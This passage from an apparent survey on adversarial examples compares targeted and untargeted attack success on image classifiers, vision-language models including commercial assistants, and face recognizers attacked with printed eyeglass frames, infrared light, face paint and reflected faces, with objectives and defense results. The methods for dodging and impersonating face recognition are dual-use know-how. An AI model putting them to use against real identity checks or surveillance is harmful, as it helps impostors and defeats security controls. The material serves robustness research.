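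Using raw scores is not enough to make an attack transfer well. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks using Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is also based on raw scores, transferred consistently worse than those using the plain logit loss. This is probably because the penalty in Carlini and Wagner's loss stops falling once the target class has the highest score, which leaves the image close to the edge of the target's region.

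*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) describes another obstacle, which it calls the restoring effect. Some attacks counter it with an extra loss that pushes the image away from its original label.

### Current transfer rates

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many attacks under common conditions. They used ResNet-50 to compute changes to 1,000 images with a budget of 16, running 10 iterations for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. They then tested the altered images on ResNet-50 itself, seven other undefended networks and five defenses. Four of the seven were vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and have a considerably different design from ResNet-50.

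The table gives success rates for four of the attacks. OPS and L2T both compute gradients under many transformations, and L2T learns which combination to use at each step. The method from *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many small regions of the image as well as the whole. The first column of numbers gives the mean success rate over the seven undefended networks, and ViT is one of the four transformers.

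| Attack | Goal | Seven undefended networks | ViT | All thirteen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | any wrong label | 96.5% | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| OPS | chosen label | 23.7% | 13.0% | 37.7% |
| L2T | any wrong label | 85.5% | 63.2% | 76.4% |
| L2T | chosen label | 77.6% | 41.5% | 56.6% |
| Everywhere | chosen label | 54.0% | 23.0% | 41.3% |
| Logit | chosen label | 14.6% | 2.4% | 14.8% |

L2T was the best targeted attack on the undefended networks, with a success rate of 77.6%, compared with 96.5% for the best untargeted attack. This gap of 19 points is far smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found with single surrogates. Targeted attacks are harder on ViT, where the gap is 49 points. Wang and colleagues report higher rates for L2T than for Everywhere, although they describe Everywhere as the state of the art among targeted attacks that transform the input.

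On Visformer, another transformer, the targeted version of L2T even produced the chosen label more often (93.6%) than the untargeted version produced any wrong label (88.0%). The untargeted attack evidently searched less well, probably because it ran for only 10 steps while the targeted attack ran for 300, so the comparison favors the targeted attack.

Against defended models, the comparison is unfair in the other direction. Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as an untargeted success, even if the model would have mislabeled the original photograph too. Even their weakest untargeted attacks scored about 40% against a network trained on adversarial examples, which suggests that the network's ordinary errors account for most of that score. Such errors hardly ever produce a chosen label, and L2T's targeted rate against the same network was 0.2%. Subtracting each model's error rate on unaltered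 images would give a fairer comparison.

Targeted attacks generally do poorly against defenses, but OPS is an exception. It produced the chosen label in 45.2% of cases against the network trained on adversarial examples, and its average success rate was higher against the five defenses than against the seven undefended networks. This result is odd enough to need independent confirmation.

Zhao and colleagues reported that the plain logit loss outperformed TTP, which trains a separate image-generating network for each target label. In the 2026 benchmark, however, TTP averaged 29.9% over the thirteen tests, twice the rate of the logit attack. The logit attack may have had poor settings in the benchmark, because it produced the chosen label on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself, where it had full access and most other targeted attacks succeeded nearly every time. Its low transfer rate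 is therefore weak evidence against the method.

The attack in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) had an average success rate of 86.5% against four transformers, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. This appears to be an untargeted rate and is 13.7 percentage points above the best earlier method in that comparison.

### Models that answer in words

Vision-language models take an image and produce text, such as a caption. They have no fixed list of labels, so researchers must decide how much a caption must differ from a description of the original picture, or how closely it must match the target, before they count an attack as successful.

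*SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports untargeted and targeted success rates on the same models. On UniDiffuser, which can generate captions, OPS fooled the model in 94.4% of cases and reached the target in 52.3%. For M-Attack, a method designed for vision-language models, the rates were 73.3% and 23.1%. On several other models, M-Attack's untargeted rate was about 30% to 40% and its targeted rate 4% to 11%. Across these results, the untargeted rate was roughly two to seven times the targeted one.

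Tests on commercial models usually measure only one goal, either any wrong output or a chosen one. An untargeted attack in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) succeeded in 67.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 67.7% on Claude 3.5. The attack counted as successful if a separate model rated the caption's similarity to the image below a reference level. *DarkLLM* (2026) reports that M-Attack produced captions matching a chosen target in 65% of cases on GPT-4o, 42% on Gemini 3 Flash and 34% on GPT-5-mini.

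The two figures for GPT-4o are nearly equal, but they come from different attacks and scoring rules, so we can't conclude from them that the two goals are equally easy on that model. M-Attack's targeted rate of 65% on GPT-4o is nearly three times its rate on UniDiffuser. This may be because GPT-4o is easier to attack, or because the rule for what counts as a match was more lenient.

### What an untargeted success is worth

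Untargeted attacks have higher success rates, but Carlini and Wagner called them "strictly less powerful" than targeted ones because the attacker doesn't control the result. Kurakin and colleagues gave the example of one sled-dog breed being mistaken for another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) measured how often the wrong label is that close to the true one.

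In one study of 289,244 altered images that had transferred between seven networks, including two vision transformers, 71% received a wrong label that was already among the five most probable for the original photograph. Some of the images were made using PGD with a budget of 38, and the rest using Carlini and Wagner's attack. Of the images made from photographs of dogs and other canines, 84.6% were labeled as another canine.

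ImageNet has unusually many canine classes, 130 out of 1,000, but this explains only a small part of the result. If wrong labels were spread evenly, about 13% of these images would have received another canine label. Cats and their relatives have only 13 classes, so an even spread would give about 1%, but the actual figure was 51.3%. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) likewise found that the most common labels after an attack are generally close to the original class in both appearance and meaning.

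These results considerably weaken the case for treating a high untargeted success rate as a measure of danger. Suppose an untargeted attack changes the label on 90 of 100 photographs of dogs, and the wrong labels follow the pattern that Ozbulak and colleagues found. Only about 14 of the photographs would get a label outside the canine group. But a similar label can still be dangerous. A stop sign and a speed limit sign are both traffic signs, and a self-driving car that confuses them could kill someone.

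Aiming at a distant label may be a better way to cause a serious error, even if that exact label doesn't transfer, but the evidence is mixed. Clarifai gave unrelated labels to more than half of Liu and colleagues' targeted images. Ozbulak and colleagues also aimed their images at a target label, but the second network gave most of them a similar label. The results probably differ partly because Ozbulak and colleagues stopped changing an image once it had fooled the networks, which favors the nearest wrong label, while Liu and colleagues always ran 100 iterations and allowed large changes.

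## Printed eyeglass frames and other disguises worn by a person

The attacks on image classifiers described so far change the image file. A person in front of a camera controls only her appearance, while the light, the camera and her movements affect every pixel of the picture. In the first tests with printed eyeglass frames, dodging nearly always worked, but impersonation worked well for some targets and rarely for others.

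### Three recognizers

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked three closed-set recognizers with full knowledge of each. The largest was VGGFace, a published network that recognized 2,622 celebrities. They retrained its last part to make two smaller recognizers, one for ten people (five from their laboratory and five celebrities) and one for 143 people (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). The people who would wear the frames had to be included in training, because a closed-set network can't identify a stranger correctly and every dodge by a stranger would therefore count as a success. On unaltered photographs, both smaller networks were right about 97% of the time.

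The first tests were digital. When the software could change the whole face, dodging and impersonation both succeeded every time with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel. Such a faint pattern would not survive printing and scanning, which introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel. Sharif and colleagues therefore confined the changes to thick eyeglass frames that covered about 6.5% of the image. Dodging still succeeded every time on all three networks. Impersonation succeeded every time on the two smaller networks and in 91.67% of attempts on VGGFace. The researchers suspected that, with so many people for VGGFace to tell apart, the regions of other people lay between some attackers and their targets.

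### Pose, smoothness and printable colors

A pattern on printed frames has to work in many slightly different pictures. The software therefore adds up the loss over a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer, and shifts and rotates the frames a little at every step. Two more terms penalize patterns that a camera or printer would distort. With $r$ as the pattern and $t$ as the target, the objective is

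$$\min_{r} \; \sum_{x \in X} J(x + r, \, t) \; + \; \kappa_1 \, TV(r) \; + \; \kappa_2 \, NPS(r)$$

The weights $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set how much the two penalties count. For dodging, the first term becomes the negative of the loss on the wearer's own label.

$TV$ is the total variation, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbors:

$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

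Total variation, a measure of the differences between adjacent pixels, is low for a smooth pattern. Cameras do not capture extreme differences accurately, so a pattern that depends on them may stop working once someone wears it. Smooth patterns also look more natural.

$NPS$ is the non-printability score. For a pixel of color $\hat{p}$, it is the product of the distances between that color and each color in a sample $P$ of those the printer can produce:

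$$NPS(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} \lvert \hat{p} - p \rvert$$

If a pixel's color is in the sample, one of the distances is zero, so the product is zero and the color adds no penalty. The pattern's score is the sum of these products over its pixels.

These requirements leave fewer patterns to choose from. This probably hinders an impersonator more than a dodger, who can use any remaining pattern that makes the model output any wrong name.

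### Results for each wearer and target

The researchers Mahmood Sharif, Sruti Bhagavatula and Lujo Bauer wore the frames themselves. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. Each session produced 30 to 50 photographs, and the success rate is the share of photographs in which the attack reached its goal. The last column counts only photographs in which the target's probability exceeded the recognizer's threshold, which was 0.85 for the network that recognizes ten people and 0.90 for the one that recognizes 143.

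| Recognizer | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Bauer | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | Bhagavatula | 97.22% | Sharif | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | Sharif | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | Bauer | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | Bhagavatula | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
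| 143 people | Sharif | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The six cases average 96% for dodging, 68% for impersonation and 54% for impersonation with a threshold. The table has no threshold column for dodging, and a threshold can only make dodging easier.

Success rates varied far more for impersonation than for dodging, and obvious resemblance does not explain the variation. Bauer, a 41-year-old man, passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in most photographs, while Sharif seldom passed as another man, Clive Owen.

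Eyeglasses may be part of the reason, because Sharif was the only person in the ten-person training set who wore them, and the network had probably learned to associate them with him. He never dodged that network with the standard frames, and he needed larger ones that covered 10% of the image to reach the 80% in the table. He also needed larger frames to impersonate Owen. Bhagavatula was impersonating Sharif on the same network, so its association of glasses with him may have helped her. The team could only suggest that the failures with Owen and Powell occurred because some targets are particularly difficult for some people to impersonate.

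Forty photographs of one person in one pair of frames are closer to one trial than to forty, so the study has in effect about six trials of each goal. That is too few to estimate how often a random pair would succeed. Sharif and colleagues point out that a success rate of one in six can still be enough to open a door if the system allows unlimited attempts. The same rate is of little use against surveillance.

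They also attacked Face++, a commercial recognition service, without access to its model. They trained it to recognize the same ten people. Randomly colored glasses were enough to dodge it in several photographs, so they concentrated on impersonation. Impersonation succeeded for all four pairs of attacker and target in each of three runs, after an average of 25 to 134 queries depending on the pair. The glasses existed only in the image files, so the test shows what an attacker can do with repeated queries but not whether printed frames would have worked.

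### Frames designed by a trained generator

In *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) trained a network, the generator, to design the frames. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's patterns from real eyeglass designs. The generator's training rewards patterns that fool both the discriminator and the face recognizer.

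Let $F_c$ be the probability that the recognizer assigns to person $c$, and $y$ the wearer. The quantities that the generator tries to raise are

$$\text{dodging:} \;\; \sum_{c \neq y} F_c - F_y = 1 - 2F_y \qquad\qquad \text{impersonation:} \;\; F_t - \sum_{c \neq t} F_c = 2F_t - 1$$

The shorter forms follow because the probabilities add up to 1.

The same three people wore the new frames against four recognizers. Two were based on VGGFace and two on OpenFace, a much smaller network. For each network, one recognizer covered ten people and the other 143. The wearers moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle. This time the team measured success over video frames, about 75 per attack, and repeated the attacks with the 2016 method.

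| Average over 12 combinations of wearer and recognizer | Generator | 2016 method |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | 97% | 67% |
| Impersonation | 68% | 31% |

The generator's dodging rate never fell below 81%. Its impersonation rate ranged from 3%, when Bhagavatula impersonated Daniel Radcliffe, to 100%. If only high-confidence identifications count, the average impersonation rate falls to 37%, and the rate for four of the twelve combinations falls to zero.

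In the often-quoted comparison of about 70% with 31%, the lower figure partly reflects a harder test. The 2016 method had averaged 68% in its own study, but here it faced more head movement and recognizers that had seen everyone in glasses during training. The team also changed targets when an impersonation failed, which happened mainly because the generator had produced extreme colors that the printer could not reproduce. The twelve results took 22 attempts, and counting the ten abandoned targets as zero would reduce the generator's average from 68% to 37%. The paper lists the same final targets for both methods, which favors the generator because the team replaced targets based on the generator's failures.

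Dodging rates need a different correction because ordinary glasses also cause mistakes. To reduce these mistakes, Sharif and colleagues added pictures with harmless generated frames to the training data. On the OpenFace network for 143 people, harmless frames still led to a wrong name in 22% of cases, but to the name of a randomly chosen target in fewer than 1%. On the VGGFace networks, they led to a wrong name in only 3% to 5% of cases, so glasses alone explain little of the high dodging rates there.

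The number of people a recognizer can identify may also affect how often attacks succeed. The generator's average success rate for impersonation was 80% on the ten-person networks and 55% on the 143-person ones, while its rate for dodging rose from 96% to 99%. Extra identities could explain both changes, since they add wrong people a dodger can be mistaken for and competitors to an impersonator's target. But in the 2016 results, impersonation averaged 64% on the smaller network and 72% on the larger, and every average comes from only a few pairs.

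The team repeated the test with the wearers holding still, in lighting that ranged from dim, as in a corridor, to bright, as in a shop. The generator's training now included photographs taken at several light levels, and it averaged 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation.

In digital tests in the same paper, impersonation succeeded much less often under a tight limit on the perturbation. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, with changes inside the frames capped at 0.47, the 2016 method dodged every time and impersonated in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the recognizer. With a cap of 0.12, PGD dodged in 37% to 85% of cases and impersonated in 3% to 13%.

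### Infrared light from a cap

Infrared light is invisible to people, but many cameras record it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Invisible Mask*, used small infrared lamps on a cap to shine spots of light onto the wearer's face. They attacked FaceNet, an open-set recognizer, with full knowledge of the model. They report success rates of 100% for dodging and over 70% for impersonation, but the two figures come from very different tests.

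The dodging figure comes from one wearer in one five-second video. The software found no face in any frame, so FaceNet had nothing to compare. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues had treated hiding from the face detector in this way as a separate attack.

In physical impersonation tests, one wearer tried four targets and succeeded with all four. Zhou and colleagues had picked the targets at random from people whose photographs were already close to matching the wearer's. A match required a squared distance below FaceNet's threshold of 1.242, and the targets started between 1.242 and 1.4. The final distances ranged from 1.078 to 1.235, so one attempt succeeded by less than 0.01. The wearer had ten minutes per target to adjust the light while watching the distance change.

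The figure of over 70% comes from a computer simulation. Zhou and colleagues added simulated spots of light to photographs of three people and calculated whether the result would match each face in Labeled Faces in the Wild.

| Squared distance before the attack | Angle before the attack | Simulated impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.242 to 1.4 | 68° to 73° | 73% to 76% |
| 1.4 to 1.55 | 73° to 77° | 47% to 48% |
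| 1.55 to 1.7 | 77° to 81° | 14% to 19% |

Only the most similar pairs reach 70%, and they start within 5 degrees of the threshold. Zhou and colleagues left out pairs beyond 1.7 and recommended choosing an attacker who looks more like the target. If FaceNet embeddings of different people cluster around 90 degrees apart, as Andrews and colleagues found for other recognizers, the simulation left out most possible targets.

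They limited the physical tests because they were worried about the effect of strong infrared light on volunteers' skin. They estimated that the light was about 50% more intense than sunlight.

### Face paint on twenty people

The 2026 face paint study by Borsukiewicz and colleagues tests only dodging, but on more people and recognizers. Their attacker is much weaker than the one in the eyeglass studies because one pattern must work on every face and against models not used to compute it. They painted 20 people with one random and two optimized patterns and took 1,120 photographs, some without paint, in five poses and at two distances.

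They tested ten recognizers: seven convolutional networks and three transformers. The table shows the share of same-person comparisons that failed for seven of the ten, and the last row shows the average for all ten.

| Recognizer | No paint | Random pattern | Best optimized pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 0.5% | 9.2% | 51.3% |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 1.4% | 10.0% | 44.7% |
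| IResNet50, trained on synthetic faces (SFace) | 1.1% | 9.8% | 32.0% |
| IResNet50, trained on real faces | 0.6% | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| IResNet100 | 0% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| TransFace (transformer) | 0% | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.9% |
| Average of all ten | 0.5% | 5.1% | 19.8% |

With the best pattern, dodging succeeded in about one comparison in five, and in about one in twenty on some of the stronger models. It rarely succeeded even on TransFace, the network used to compute the pattern. When Borsukiewicz and colleagues had an image generator paint the same pattern onto photographs, 74% of comparisons failed. A simulated disguise can therefore give a very misleading idea of how the real one will perform.

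The consistent lighting made this test harder for the dodger. All the photographs of a participant were taken on the same day, so they matched each other unusually well before anyone applied paint, and a dodge had to change the embedding a lot. But in the eyeglass studies, steady light probably helped the attacker by keeping the printed colors close to the computed ones. Several participants also said that the paint stopped their phones from recognizing them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think phones may use stricter thresholds, but they did not measure how often the phones failed to recognize participants.

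### A reflected face

In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) aim mainly for impersonation. They adapted Pepper's ghost, a nineteenth-century stage illusion, so that the camera sees a reflection of the target's face over the attacker's. The attack requires no access to the recognizer. In the tests, portraits of 100 people on a laptop screen stood in for live attackers, and the researchers filmed them through the reflection.

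In the reported results, ArcFace accepted 32.75% of the 8,482 video frames as another person at a false accept rate of 5%. Most of these frames matched someone who was neither the attacker nor the target.

| Recognizer | Target, at 5% false accepts | Third person, at 5% | Target, at 1% false accepts | Third person, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% | 0% |
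| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% | 0% |
| VGGFace | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% | 13.46% |

Impersonation of the chosen target therefore never exceeded 9.3%, and on ArcFace it fell to zero at the stricter setting. The matches with uninvolved people are weak evidence of the illusion's effect, because a false accept rate of 5% is very loose. At that rate, comparing a face with 98 such people would produce about five false matches on average without any attack.

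Dodging was much more common. At the looser setting, between 38% and 63% of frames no longer matched the person in the portrait, depending on the recognizer. The highest rate was for MagFace, which also failed to match about 15% of portraits without a reflection.

These rates cover video frames with both faint and strong reflections, so they may understate the effect of the strongest ones. An attacker may also need only one frame to be accepted. At the looser setting, AdaFace and buffalo_l each accepted at least one frame as the target in 27 of the 100 videos. At the stricter setting, AdaFace did so in 22 videos and buffalo_l in 27.

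### Spoof checks and other obstacles

Many systems also run a spoof check to detect a photograph, screen or mask presented in place of a live face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested three such checks, which accepted 80% to 96% of frames with strong reflections as live. But the checks also accepted 90% to 95% of frames without any reflection, which showed only a portrait on a laptop screen. A working check should have rejected those frames too, so the experiment can't show that the illusion would get a real person past one. The experiment also did not include sensors that measure depth with structured light.

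Neither eyeglass study tested the printed frames against a spoof check. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues argued that these checks largely stop masks and downloaded photographs. A live person in glasses may well be harder to detect. In digital tests on the two VGGFace networks, the 2019 study included a detector trained to spot adversarial changes. The generator learned to fool the detector and the recognizer together, with success rates of 100% for dodging and 90% to 100% for impersonation, but the frames became more conspicuous.

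*Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) calls attacks with accessories such as glasses impractical because airports and many other places with automated recognition require people to remove them. This objection applies to most impersonators, who have to present themselves at a checkpoint, but much less to someone who wants to dodge a street camera.

Most attackers also lack the full knowledge of the recognizer that the wearers in the eyeglass and infrared studies had. *RSTAM* (2022), which presents an impersonation attack for black-box systems, describes these systems as hard to attack with the eyeglass method and impersonation as harder than dodging. Tong and colleagues found that knowing the network's architecture matters considerably more in black-box attacks than knowing its training data. An attacker with plenty of photographs of the right people may therefore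 still fail if she computes her frames on a network with the wrong architecture.

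## Benchmarks that test both goals on the same face recognizers

The eyeglass studies tried dodging and impersonation on the same recognizers, but with only three wearers. Tests on stored photographs can cover far more recognizers, attacks and pairs of people under the same conditions. Two collections of such tests, RobFR (2020) and FACESEC (2021), give different impressions of how much harder impersonation is, partly because they use different kinds of recognizer and set the match threshold differently.

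### RobFR

Yang and colleagues collected 15 ordinary face recognizers, nine recognizers with defenses, and two commercial services. They tested dodging on same-person pairs and impersonation on different-person pairs, both with full access to the target model and through surrogate models.

Some of the recognizers share an architecture but were trained with different losses, while others differ in architecture. Yang and colleagues found that architecture affects resistance to attack more than training loss does. They also concluded that the commercial services were not acceptably resistant to the attacks.

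Their own measurements with full access only partly support their statement that impersonation is generally harder than dodging, and results from transferred attacks don't support it consistently either. *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025) reports results for both goals using landmark-guided cutout, which Yang and colleagues introduced with RobFR. This attack hides parts of the face around landmarks such as the eyes while it computes the change, so that the change depends less on features that only the surrogate uses. The table compares it with the paper's own attack, combined with random resizing and padding. Both attacks used MobileFace as the surrogate and a budget of 4.

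| Recognizer | Cutout: dodging | Cutout: impersonation | 2025 attack: dodging | 2025 attack: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileFace (full access) | 99.2% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 41.4% | 38.6% | 52.6% | 47.8% |
| ShuffleNet-V1 | 45.4% | 71.7% | 58.6% | 80.8% |
| ResNet50 | 32.1% | 43.2% | 45.9% | 53.5% |

Impersonation transferred better than dodging to two of the three other recognizers. With the older attack, its lead on ShuffleNet-V1 was 26 points. With full access, both goals succeeded so often that the rates don't show which was easier. The newer attack raised the average transfer rate by 13 points for dodging and 10 for impersonation, but the same goal remained easier on each of the three recognizers.

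Differences in threshold could produce this pattern. Two photographs of the same person might have embeddings 50 degrees apart, in the middle of the range that Andrews and colleagues measured, and two photographs of strangers might have embeddings 90 degrees apart. RobFR's ResNet50 accepts pairs within 79 degrees as a match, so dodging would have to move the embedding 29 degrees and impersonation only 11. AM-IR, another RobFR recognizer, has a threshold of 62.7 degrees, so dodging would take 12.7 degrees and impersonation 27.3. The threshold alone can therefore determine which goal looks harder. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) finds that thresholds inherited from earlier work bias the two rates in opposite directions.

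### FACESEC

FACESEC, by Tong and colleagues, tests fewer recognizers but more kinds of attacker. It varies the type of change, the attacker's knowledge and goal, and whether the attacker computes one pattern per photograph or one for a whole batch.

The attacker can add faint noise to the whole image, or make large changes only within eyeglass frames, stickers or a face mask. The stickers go on the cheeks and forehead and cover about 20% of the image. The mask carries a grid of 16 by 8 colored blocks, because cloth can't hold a fine pattern, and the software bends each half of the grid to fit the face. Tong and colleagues added these accessories to image files instead of printing them. They argue that printing adds constraints, so a recognizer that resists the digital version should also resist the physical one.

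For the closed-set tests, they trained five networks on the same 100 people, with 150 photographs of each, and tested them on one other photograph per person. Each impersonator's target was the next person on the list. The table averages the success rates over the five networks. Attackers who lacked the architecture of the network under attack used the other four networks together, and those who lacked the training photographs used different photographs of the same people.

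| Change | Goal | Neither known | Training photographs known | Architecture known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, budget of 8 | dodging | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Noise, budget of 8 | impersonation | 16% | 22% | 58% | 97% |
| Eyeglass frames | dodging | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Eyeglass frames | impersonation | 1% | 1% | 8% | 82% |
| Stickers | dodging | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Stickers | impersonation | 0% | 0% | 4% | 80% |
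| Face mask | dodging | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |
| Face mask | impersonation | 1% | 1% | 7% | 82% |

When attackers had full knowledge of the model, noise achieved both goals almost every time, while the accessories fell about 15 to 20 points short of that for impersonation. The gap between dodging and impersonation was much wider without that knowledge. Noise still dodged in 76% of cases but impersonated the target in only 16%, and the accessories almost never impersonated a chosen person. Image classifiers show the same pattern, which makes sense because a closed-set face recognizer is an image classifier with people as its classes.

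On the closed-set VGGFace network, noise computed with full knowledge of the network succeeded more often at impersonation (100%) than at dodging (94%). A successful impersonation is also a successful dodge, so the dodging attack missed some changes that were possible within the noise limit.

These percentages are fairly rough because each network was tested on 100 photographs, so a single photograph changes a rate by one percentage point. Tong and colleagues also define success as 1 minus accuracy, so a dodging rate includes any mistakes the network would have made anyway. There can't have been many such mistakes in the closed-set tests, since stickers computed with no knowledge caused errors in only 0% to 5% of cases.

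### Architecture and training data

Knowing the architecture helped the attacker much more than knowing the training photographs. For impersonation with noise, knowing the photographs raised the average success rate from 16% to 22%, and knowing the architecture raised it to 58%. With accessories, knowing the architecture made dodging a serious threat but left the impersonation success rate at 4% to 8%, and most of those successes were on FaceNet.

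The closed-set tests probably exaggerate the importance of the architecture. Tong and colleagues built each closed-set network by further training the published open-set model of the same architecture. If they built the surrogates in the same way, as their description suggests, a surrogate with its target's architecture also started from the same published weights. An attacker who knew only the architecture would not have that advantage.

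Their open-set tests offer a cleaner comparison. Noise computed on one FaceNet network dodged another, trained on different photographs, in 94% of cases. Between ArcFace networks with the same training data but different depths, the rate was only about 50%. The conclusion seems sound, although the FaceNet result comes from one pair of networks. *SIDeR* (2026) similarly reports that most existing attacks transfer poorly to FaceNet, whose features differ from those of ArcFace-based models.

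The low transfer rates also depend on the effort the attacker puts into her surrogates. When Tong and colleagues gave the attacker the training photographs but not the architecture, noise computed on the best single surrogate dodged in 32% of cases on average. Computing the noise on four networks together, with momentum, raised the rate to 79%. The same changes raised the rate for eyeglass frames only from 7% to 13%. Tong and colleagues report this comparison only for dodging, so it doesn't show how much an impersonator would gain from better surrogates.

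### Open-set recognizers and shared patterns

Tong and colleagues tested open-set recognition on pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild, at a false accept rate of 0.001. When the attacker knew nothing about the recognizer, eyeglass frames allowed dodging in 79% of cases against VGGFace and 54% against FaceNet, compared with 23% and 13% in the closed-set tests. An open-set dodge only has to prevent a match, which probably explains part of the difference.

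Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable, but dodging with noise succeeded more often against the closed-set versions (40% and 83% of cases) than against the open-set versions (26% and 55%). The open-set and closed-set tests also used different photographs, and the closed-set networks had trained on many pictures of the people they had to recognize.

Plain accessories may account for part of the open-set dodging rate, as with ordinary glasses in the eyeglass studies. Stickers covering a fifth of the image, or a mask over the mouth and nose, could prevent a match without any computed pattern. Tong and colleagues don't report results for plain accessories. In most open-set tests, impersonation with accessories computed on a surrogate succeeded less than 10% of the time.

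When twenty faces shared a pattern, the mask still dodged the closed-set networks in 71% of cases on average, but eyeglass frames did so in only 20%. Against the open-set networks, the rates were 97% for the mask and 79% for the frames. Tong and colleagues say that open-set recognizers are more fragile against every type of shared pattern, but their FaceNet results contradict this. Noise shared by five faces dodged the closed-set FaceNet every time and the open-set FaceNet in 2% of cases.

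One of the open-set results looks like a misprint. Dodging attacks on a 50-layer ArcFace network succeeded every time when ten faces shared the same stickers, but never when twenty did. With twenty faces, the attacks still succeeded at least 90% of the time against each of the other four recognizers.

All these shared patterns were for dodging. Tong and colleagues describe effective universal impersonation as an open problem. In such an attack, one pattern would make the recognizer identify many different faces as the chosen target.

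### Defenses and the two goals

Kilany and Mahfouz divide defenses into those that change how a network learns and those that process the image before recognition. The main defense of the first kind is adversarial training, in which developers attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. The second kind includes software that rejects suspicious images or tries to remove the attacker's changes.

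Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training resisted attacks best but reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. *Face-Off* (2020) also reports lower accuracy after training on equal numbers of altered and ordinary images. *Perturbation Inactivation Based Adversarial Defense for Face Recognition* (2022) reports that adversarial training brought only a negligible improvement on photographs from an existing collection of transferred attacks. The paper's own method, which removes the changes made by an attack, improved results on four commercial services. The results for adversarial training may differ because it prepares a network for particular attacks and budgets.

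Whether a defense helps equally against both goals depends partly on the threshold chosen afterwards. Suppose that an attacker can turn an embedding by up to 40 degrees before adversarial training and up to 15 degrees after it, and that embeddings start 50 degrees apart for photographs of the same person and 90 degrees apart for strangers. With a threshold of 72.5 degrees, dodging requires a turn of 22.5 degrees and impersonation requires 17.5, so the defense stops both.

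If the training also makes the network less accurate, photographs of the same person may end up 60 degrees apart. Dodging then needs a shift of only 12.5 degrees and succeeds again. The operator may then relax the threshold to 77.5 degrees so that fewer genuine users are rejected. That stops the dodge, but impersonation against the same network now needs a shift of only 12.5 degrees and succeeds.

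Many tests of defended recognizers cover only dodging or only impersonation. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested a new impersonation attack on RobFR's adversarially trained networks and found that only one was vulnerable. A different attack, which estimates gradients from repeated queries, also achieved impersonation on these networks, but its changes to the images had an average Euclidean length of up to 9, far above the usual limits.

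When Tong and colleagues tested a defense called DOA against accessories, they tested only dodging. DOA trains a network on faces partly covered by adversarial rectangles. On FaceNet, it cut the success rate of face masks from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against eyeglass frames and stickers. On VGGFace, it worked fairly well against frames and stickers but not masks. Masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. Results for one accessory therefore don't reliably predict results for another, even when the goal is the same.

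*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* tests both dodging and impersonation on defended recognizers, and its combined attack outperformed earlier ones at both. This shows that attacks on these defenses can still be improved, but it doesn't show which goal the defenses hinder more.

### A 2025 challenge with both goals

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams submitted defended recognizers. The organizers computed attacks on an ArcFace model and tested them on four submissions. They used two of the attack methods for both dodging and impersonation: PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in small patches, and SI-FGSM, which computes gradients over several scaled versions of the image.

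The table also gives each system's equal error rate on unaltered photographs, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false accept and false rejection rates are equal. Random guessing would produce 50%.

| Submission | Defense | Equal error rate, unaltered | PI-FGSM: dodging | PI-FGSM: impersonation | SI-FGSM: dodging | SI-FGSM: impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | Blurring | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
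| Gradient Ascent-0 | Image restoration | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | Image restoration | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC | Adversarial training | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

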